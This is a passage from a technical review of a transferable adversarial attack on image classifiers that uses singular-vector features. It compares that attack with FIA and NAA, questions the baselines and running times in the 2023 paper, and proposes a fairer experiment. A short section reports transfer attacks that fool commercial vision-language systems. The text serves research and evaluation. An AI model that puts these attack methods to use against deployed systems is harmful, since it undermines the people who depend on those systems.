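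Weng and colleagues suggested a defence that preserves the clean image's leading singular vectors, but a deployed classifier can't compute those vectors because it receives only the attacked image. It would have to learn features whose leading vectors stay stable under attack. An attacker who knew about such training, or about a module that reweights singular components, could build it into the surrogate and optimise against it. *Robust Feature Inference* reports better robustness against both such adaptive attacks and transfer attacks, while the claim for the SVD-driven module covers only transfer attacks.

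## How the leading-component attack compares with neuron importance

Weng and colleagues present the leading component as a substitute for neuron importance that takes less computation. FIA and NAA compute many extra gradients to estimate how much each activation matters, whereas they argue that the SVD finds the important features implicitly. In their 2023 comparison, the SVD feature attack outperforms both FIA and NAA on most targets, in about a seventh of the running time. But the attacks they compare probably differ in more than direction, and the reported timings are hard to believe.

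### What each attack computes

FIA and NAA each compute gradients on 30 altered copies of the image before the first step, then take ten steps that use only the layers up to the hidden one. That makes about 40 gradient computations per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. The SVD feature attack also needs ten if its base attack is MI-FGSM, but each step includes a decomposition and a second pass through the later layers.

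By this count, FIA should take at most about four times as long as MI-FGSM, and the SVD attack only slightly longer than MI-FGSM. Weng and colleagues' measurements support the estimate for the SVD attack. On 1,000 images, adding the SVD branch raised MI-FGSM's running time from 23.4 to 30.0 seconds, an increase of about 0.7 milliseconds per image per step. Across 11 base attacks, the branch increased running time by 22% to 31%.

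The methods also differ in when they use the true label. FIA uses it to weight the activations, while the SVD attack uses it only in the cross-entropy loss, after finding the leading component. If two classifiers shared a hidden layer, but one classified the animal in a photograph and the other the setting, FIA's weights would differ between them and the leading component would not. Finding the component without the label is a weakness if the strongest pattern in the layer has little to do with the class, but it could help if FIA's weights reflect the surrogate's own way of recognising the class.

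Another difference is that FIA and NAA compute their weights once, on the clean image, while the SVD attack recomputes the component at every step. Zhu and colleagues argue that importance weights recomputed during an attack depend more and more on the surrogate, which would favour fixing them. But in the 2026 benchmark, the Feature Momentum Adversarial Attack, which keeps updating its weights, transferred substantially better than FIA. Weng and colleagues don't report a version of their attack that keeps the clean image's component throughout.

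### The 2023 comparison

Weng and colleagues compared the attacks using four normally trained surrogates, and tested them on those four models and four adversarially trained ones. The table gives separate average success rates, in percent, for the three normally trained models not used as the surrogate and for the four adversarially trained models.

| Surrogate | Normal: FIA | Normal: NAA | Normal: SVD | Adv. trained: FIA | Adv. trained: NAA | Adv. trained: SVD |
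|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 84.6 | 36.6 | 48.6 | 55.7 |
| Inception-v4 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 35.0 | 45.8 | 59.5 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 76.6 | 78.3 | 91.0 | 48.6 | 57.3 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.0 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 45.4 | 58.4 | 66.5 |

The SVD attack has the highest success rate in 26 of the 28 pairs of surrogate and unseen target. From Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the rates are 83.2% for FIA, 85.0% for NAA and 87.8% for the SVD attack. The gaps are wider on the hardest target, an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained on adversarial images from an ensemble of models, where the rates are 20.0%, 31.5% and 38.6%.

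NAA is slightly ahead in the other two pairs, both with ResNet-152 as the surrogate. It scores 85.9% to 84.8% on Inception-v4 and 83.6% to 83.1% on Inception-ResNet-v2. With 1,000 images per test, the difference between two rates near 85% has a standard error of about 1.6 points if the tests are independent, so both pairs are effectively tied. The leads of 12.8 and 17.7 points with Inception-ResNet-v2 as the surrogate are far too large to be due to chance.

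### Where the rival figures come from

Weng and colleagues seem to have copied their results for the rival attacks FDA, FIA and NAA instead of rerunning the attacks. Of the 96 figures in their table for these attacks, 95 are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published when they introduced NAA. The exception is NAA's rate from ResNet-152 to Inception-v4, which is 85.0% in the original and 85.9% in the later table, though NAA is ahead on that pair with either figure.

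The two experiments don't match closely enough to justify copying results from one to the other. Both papers test MI-FGSM with the same perturbation limit, number of steps and decay factor, but its success rate from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4 is 41.1% in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 50.6% in Weng and colleagues'. The difference averages 8.0 points over the three unseen normally trained targets, where the SVD attack leads NAA by 3.1 points. If NAA had gained as much from the change of set-up, it would have beaten the SVD attack.

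The choice of images explains only part of this at best. Zhang and colleagues drew theirs at random from ImageNet's validation set, while Weng and colleagues generally used the 2017 competition images. But Wang, Guo and colleagues also used the competition images, and their MI-FGSM rate for this pair was 41.6%. The models may also differ slightly, since the code Weng and colleagues released uses networks converted from TensorFlow to PyTorch.

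For the other three surrogates, MI-FGSM's average differs by only 1.6 to 2.1 points between the two papers. Differences in set-up therefore can't explain the SVD attack's large lead with Inception-ResNet-v2.

### The unnamed base attack

A bigger uncertainty is which base attack was used for the SVD results. FIA and NAA both use MI-FGSM to update the image. Weng and colleagues write that they used the same settings and data augmentation as NAA, but they don't name the base attack. Their released code has a script for each family of base attacks, with no indication of which one produced the comparison.

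The attack compared with neuron importance can't have been built on plain MI-FGSM in the paper's usual set-up. In the main experiments, adversarial examples made on Inception-v3 using MI-FGSM with the SVD branch fooled Inception-v4 only 55.2% of the time, against 87.8% in the comparison. The other four base attacks in those experiments also fell short of 87.8% on this pair, and the best of them, VT-MI-FGSM, reached 80.6% with the branch.

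Zhang and colleagues published a second set of NAA results that may be a fairer comparison. They combined every attack with random resizing and padding (DIM) and with PIM, which takes larger steps and passes the excess over the pixel limit to neighbouring pixels. The table below gives average success rates on the three unseen normally trained targets. The last column comes from Zhang and colleagues and the others from Weng and colleagues.

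| Surrogate | SVD with MI-FGSM | NAA with MI-FGSM | SVD, base attack not named | NAA with PIM and DIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.0 | 81.5 | 84.6 | 87.1 |
| Inception-v4 | 52.4 | 80.8 | 85.9 | 89.2 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 61.2 | 78.3 | 91.0 | 82.4 |
| ResNet-152 | 56.0 | 85.1 | 84.8 | 91.0 |

When both methods use plain MI-FGSM, NAA is ahead by 17 to 31 points on every surrogate. This isn't a fair test of the directions either, because NAA averages gradients over 30 copies while the SVD attack uses a single image at each step. But it does show that the leading component alone doesn't explain the SVD attack's high rates in the 2023 comparison.

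When NAA is combined with PIM and DIM, the SVD attack leads it in 14 of the 28 pairs, down from 26. Its average lead across all pairs falls from 8.9 points to 3.2, and nearly all of the remaining lead comes from Inception-ResNet-v2. On the other three surrogates, the SVD attack averages 71.1% and NAA 70.9%. FIA also improves with augmentation. Wang, Guo and colleagues reported that FIA with PIM and DIM reached 87.8% from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, the same as the SVD attack.

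By "data augmentation", Weng and colleagues may have meant PIM and DIM. If so, they compared an augmented SVD attack with unaugmented versions of FIA and NAA. But PIM and DIM might not be enough to explain the 87.8% result from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM with PIM and DIM but no feature-level method reached 70.0% on the same transfer. The SVD branch would have to add nearly 18 points to that, and the most it added to any base attack against any target elsewhere in Weng and colleagues' paper was 12.1.

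The phrase could also refer to the 30 copies that NAA uses to estimate importance. An SVD attack that averaged its gradient over 30 copies at each of ten steps would compute 300 gradients per image, compared with about 40 for NAA. Some of its success would come from the averaging, which also helps attacks that don't use singular vectors.

Both readings are inferences, and Weng and colleagues may have done something else. But under either reading, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of direction.

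Comparisons on defended models have the same problem, because which method does better depends on the base attack. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, NAA with PIM and DIM scored 46.8% against random resizing and padding and 62.9% against NIPS-r3, a defence from the 2017 competition. The SVD attack scored lower than this when added to TI-DIM (34.3% and 41.2%) but higher when added to S²I-TI-DIM (75.1% and 80.1%).

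### Different layers

The two methods also attack different layers. Zhang and colleagues tested NAA at six depths of Inception-v3, and it transferred best when it attacked Mixed_5b, the layer they used, or a nearby layer. Attacks on deeper layers fooled the surrogate more often but transferred less well, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to overfitting. The SVD attack worked best at Mixed-6e, a deeper layer.

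For Inception-v3, each method therefore had a layer that suited it. This is less certain for Inception-ResNet-v2, where the SVD attack has its largest lead. NAA attacks an early convolution in that network, Conv2d_4a, and Zhang and colleagues report no tests of other layers there. NAA fooled the surrogate itself only 93.0% of the time, its lowest rate across the four surrogates, and FIA fooled it only 88.7% of the time at the equivalent layer. PIM and DIM also improved NAA's transfer less on this surrogate than on the others.

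NAA might have done better with a deeper layer, in which case the SVD attack's lead would be partly due to layer choice. But the SVD branch also gave its largest average gains over the base attacks on this surrogate, so the leading component may be unusually useful there.

### Running times

Weng and colleagues report these times for 1,000 images with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, on a single 2080 Ti graphics card:

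| Attack | Seconds |
|---|---|
| FDA | 1,421 |
| FIA | 7,081 |
| NAA | 7,163 |
| SVD | 1,029 |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the 23 seconds the paper gives for MI-FGSM. FDA computes one gradient per step, like MI-FGSM, but appears to take 61 times as long. FIA should take at most four times as long as MI-FGSM, but in the table it takes about 300 times as long.

The most likely explanation is that Weng and colleagues timed the rival attacks with much slower code. In the table, FIA takes five times as long as FDA, close to the factor of four expected from counting gradients. The slowdown therefore seems to affect the rivals roughly equally and to come from the implementation rather than the computation needed to estimate importance.

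The SVD attack's time of 1,029 seconds can be interpreted in two ways. If Weng and colleagues used their own faster code, this is 34 times as long as the SVD attack takes with MI-FGSM. It is close to the 998 seconds they report for the SVD branch with S²I-TI-DIM, which averages gradients over 20 copies at each step. The comparison would then involve roughly 20 to 35 gradients per step, which would also help explain the high success rates. PIM and DIM alone wouldn't take this long, because a similar combination with the SVD branch took only 50 seconds.

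If the experiments all used the slower code instead, the attack could have computed a single gradient per step. It would then need less computation than FIA and NAA, but the jump from 55.2% to 87.8% would be harder to explain.

Judging roughly by gradient counts, FIA would take at most about 94 seconds to compute its 40 gradients if its code were as efficient as MI-FGSM's. The SVD attack with MI-FGSM, at 30 seconds, would be about three times as fast as FIA but much less successful. If the SVD attack in the comparison really took 1,029 seconds on the faster code, that is about 11 times as long as FIA would take. The SVD branch adds little computation, but reaching the success rates in the 2023 comparison may require much more.

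### The 2026 benchmark

The February 2026 benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues independently tests FIA and NAA under equal settings. It doesn't include the SVD feature attack, although it covers two other attacks that Weng developed with co-workers.

The benchmark puts FIA and NAA in a group of 17 attacks that replace or extend the usual loss. All 17 use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the same 1,000 images, ten steps and a perturbation limit of 16, and nearly all use MI-FGSM for the updates. The table gives success rates in percent on six of the targets. ViT, PiT and Visformer are vision transformers, and BFA is the feature-weighting attack that did best in the group.

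| Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 |
| FIA | 71.2 | 65.8 | 40.2 | 12.6 | 19.9 | 33.2 |
| NAA | 61.6 | 58.6 | 38.2 | 19.5 | 29.6 | 36.6 |
| BFA | 94.1 | 92.3 | 84.8 | 52.7 | 73.2 | 85.8 |

FIA does better than NAA on the three convolutional networks but worse on the three transformers. Zhang and colleagues had found NAA ahead of FIA on every unseen target, but they tested no transformers. The benchmark lists averages of 38.6% for FIA, 40.5% for NAA and 38.3% for MI-FGSM over all 13 models, including the surrogate and five defences. However, the 13 individual rates for FIA average 41.0%, so it is uncertain whether FIA or NAA does better overall.

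FIA and NAA improve on MI-FGSM much less here than in their original papers. FIA originally roughly doubled MI-FGSM's success rate for attacks transferred from Inception-v3 to Inception-v4, but here it adds only 2.8 percentage points for attacks transferred from ResNet-50 to Inception-v3. The choice of layer may be part of the reason, since the earlier papers didn't use ResNet-50 as a surrogate. NAA fools the ResNet-50 surrogate only 84.7% of the time, a lower rate than for any surrogate in Zhang and colleagues' tests, which suggests its settings didn't suit this network.

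The results still weaken the case for using FIA and NAA as the main baselines for the SVD attack. By 2026, BFA and several other attacks that modify hidden features transferred far better than either. Beating FIA and NAA, even in a fair test, wouldn't show that the leading component is competitive with these newer methods.

In their benchmark, Wang, Ge and colleagues also describe common faults in how papers compare attacks. Several newer methods fail to beat older ones that their papers left out. Other papers compare attacks of different kinds, such as an input transformation against a change to the gradient, even though an attacker could combine the two. Wang, Ge and colleagues recommend comparing attacks within a category and separately testing how well attacks combine.

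This matters for the SVD attack because it adds a branch to a base attack and can benefit from whatever that base attack does. Wang, Ge and colleagues also ask researchers to report how much computation their attacks use, since many recent attacks improve by averaging gradients over more copies of the image. Weng and colleagues did report running times, but a total time is of limited use without the base attack and the number of gradients.

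Two other recommended steps can change the results. One is to use the current pretrained ResNet weights in torchvision, which were trained with stronger augmentation and are more robust. The other is to save adversarial images in an ordinary format such as PNG before testing them, because an image file can't store the exact decimal values that an attack computes.

### Transformers and vision-language models

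Weng and colleagues did not test the method on vision transformers, but an attacker could apply it to one by treating each image patch as a position and decomposing the resulting matrix. LRS-Attack uses transformers, but its added sparse parts would make it hard to tell how the leading component performs alone.

Neuron importance had mixed results on the benchmark's transformers, but OPS, which averages over many image transformations and random perturbations, fooled one of them, ViT, 90.6% of the time with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The poor results for FIA and NAA therefore reflect the limits of those methods more than a general difficulty in transferring attacks from convolutional networks to transformers.

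Transfer attacks also work on vision-language models, which take an image and text and answer in text. *Transferable and Stealthy Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (Yao, Zhu and Zhang, 2026) reports success against open-source models, adversarially trained models and commercial systems, including GPT-5 and Grok-4, which have both since been replaced by newer models.

Progressive Semantic Infusion uses a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. It adds features of the attacker's chosen content during this process, so that the result still resembles a natural image. It also changes its objective gradually to avoid overfitting to one fixed target on the surrogate.

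The result shows that adversarial images can transfer to large commercial systems. But the abstract describes neither a singular value decomposition nor neuron-importance weights, so the result doesn't show that images made with either approach compared here would transfer.

### A test that would isolate the direction

A fair experiment could put all the methods into one common form. At each step, every attack would supply a matrix $G$ of weights for the hidden layer, and the same code would carry $G$ back to the pixels and pass the result to MI-FGSM. Only the direction of $G$ would matter, not its size. The experiment would compare five choices:

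1. The ordinary gradient of the loss at the hidden layer.
2. FIA's averaged gradient, with its sign reversed because FIA lowers its objective.
3. NAA's integrated attention, also reversed.
4. The SVD attack's mixed gradient, $\beta\,G_X + (1-\beta)\,D(G_Z)$.
5. The same mixture with a random non-negative rank-1 matrix in the second branch, scaled to the size of the leading component.

Every version would use the same surrogate, images, augmentation and number of gradient computations. If FIA averaged over 30 copies of each image, the ordinary gradient and the SVD attack would too. FIA and NAA could use any remaining gradient computations to average over more copies or recompute their weights.

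The choice of layer needs more care because NAA worked best at an earlier layer than the SVD attack. Running every version at several layers would show whether one direction works best at all of them or whether each direction has its own best layer. The researchers could pick a single layer for the final comparison using one set of target models, then test on a separate set that includes transformers. Recording the outcome for each image would let them compare the attacks image by image, and repeating the runs would account for variation from the random masks and transformations.

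If the SVD attack still fooled more unseen models than FIA and NAA, its advantage would come from the direction. If the ordinary gradient did as well with the same copies, the averaging would explain most of the 2023 result. If the random matrix did as well as the leading component, the benefit would come from having a second branch, regardless of its contents.
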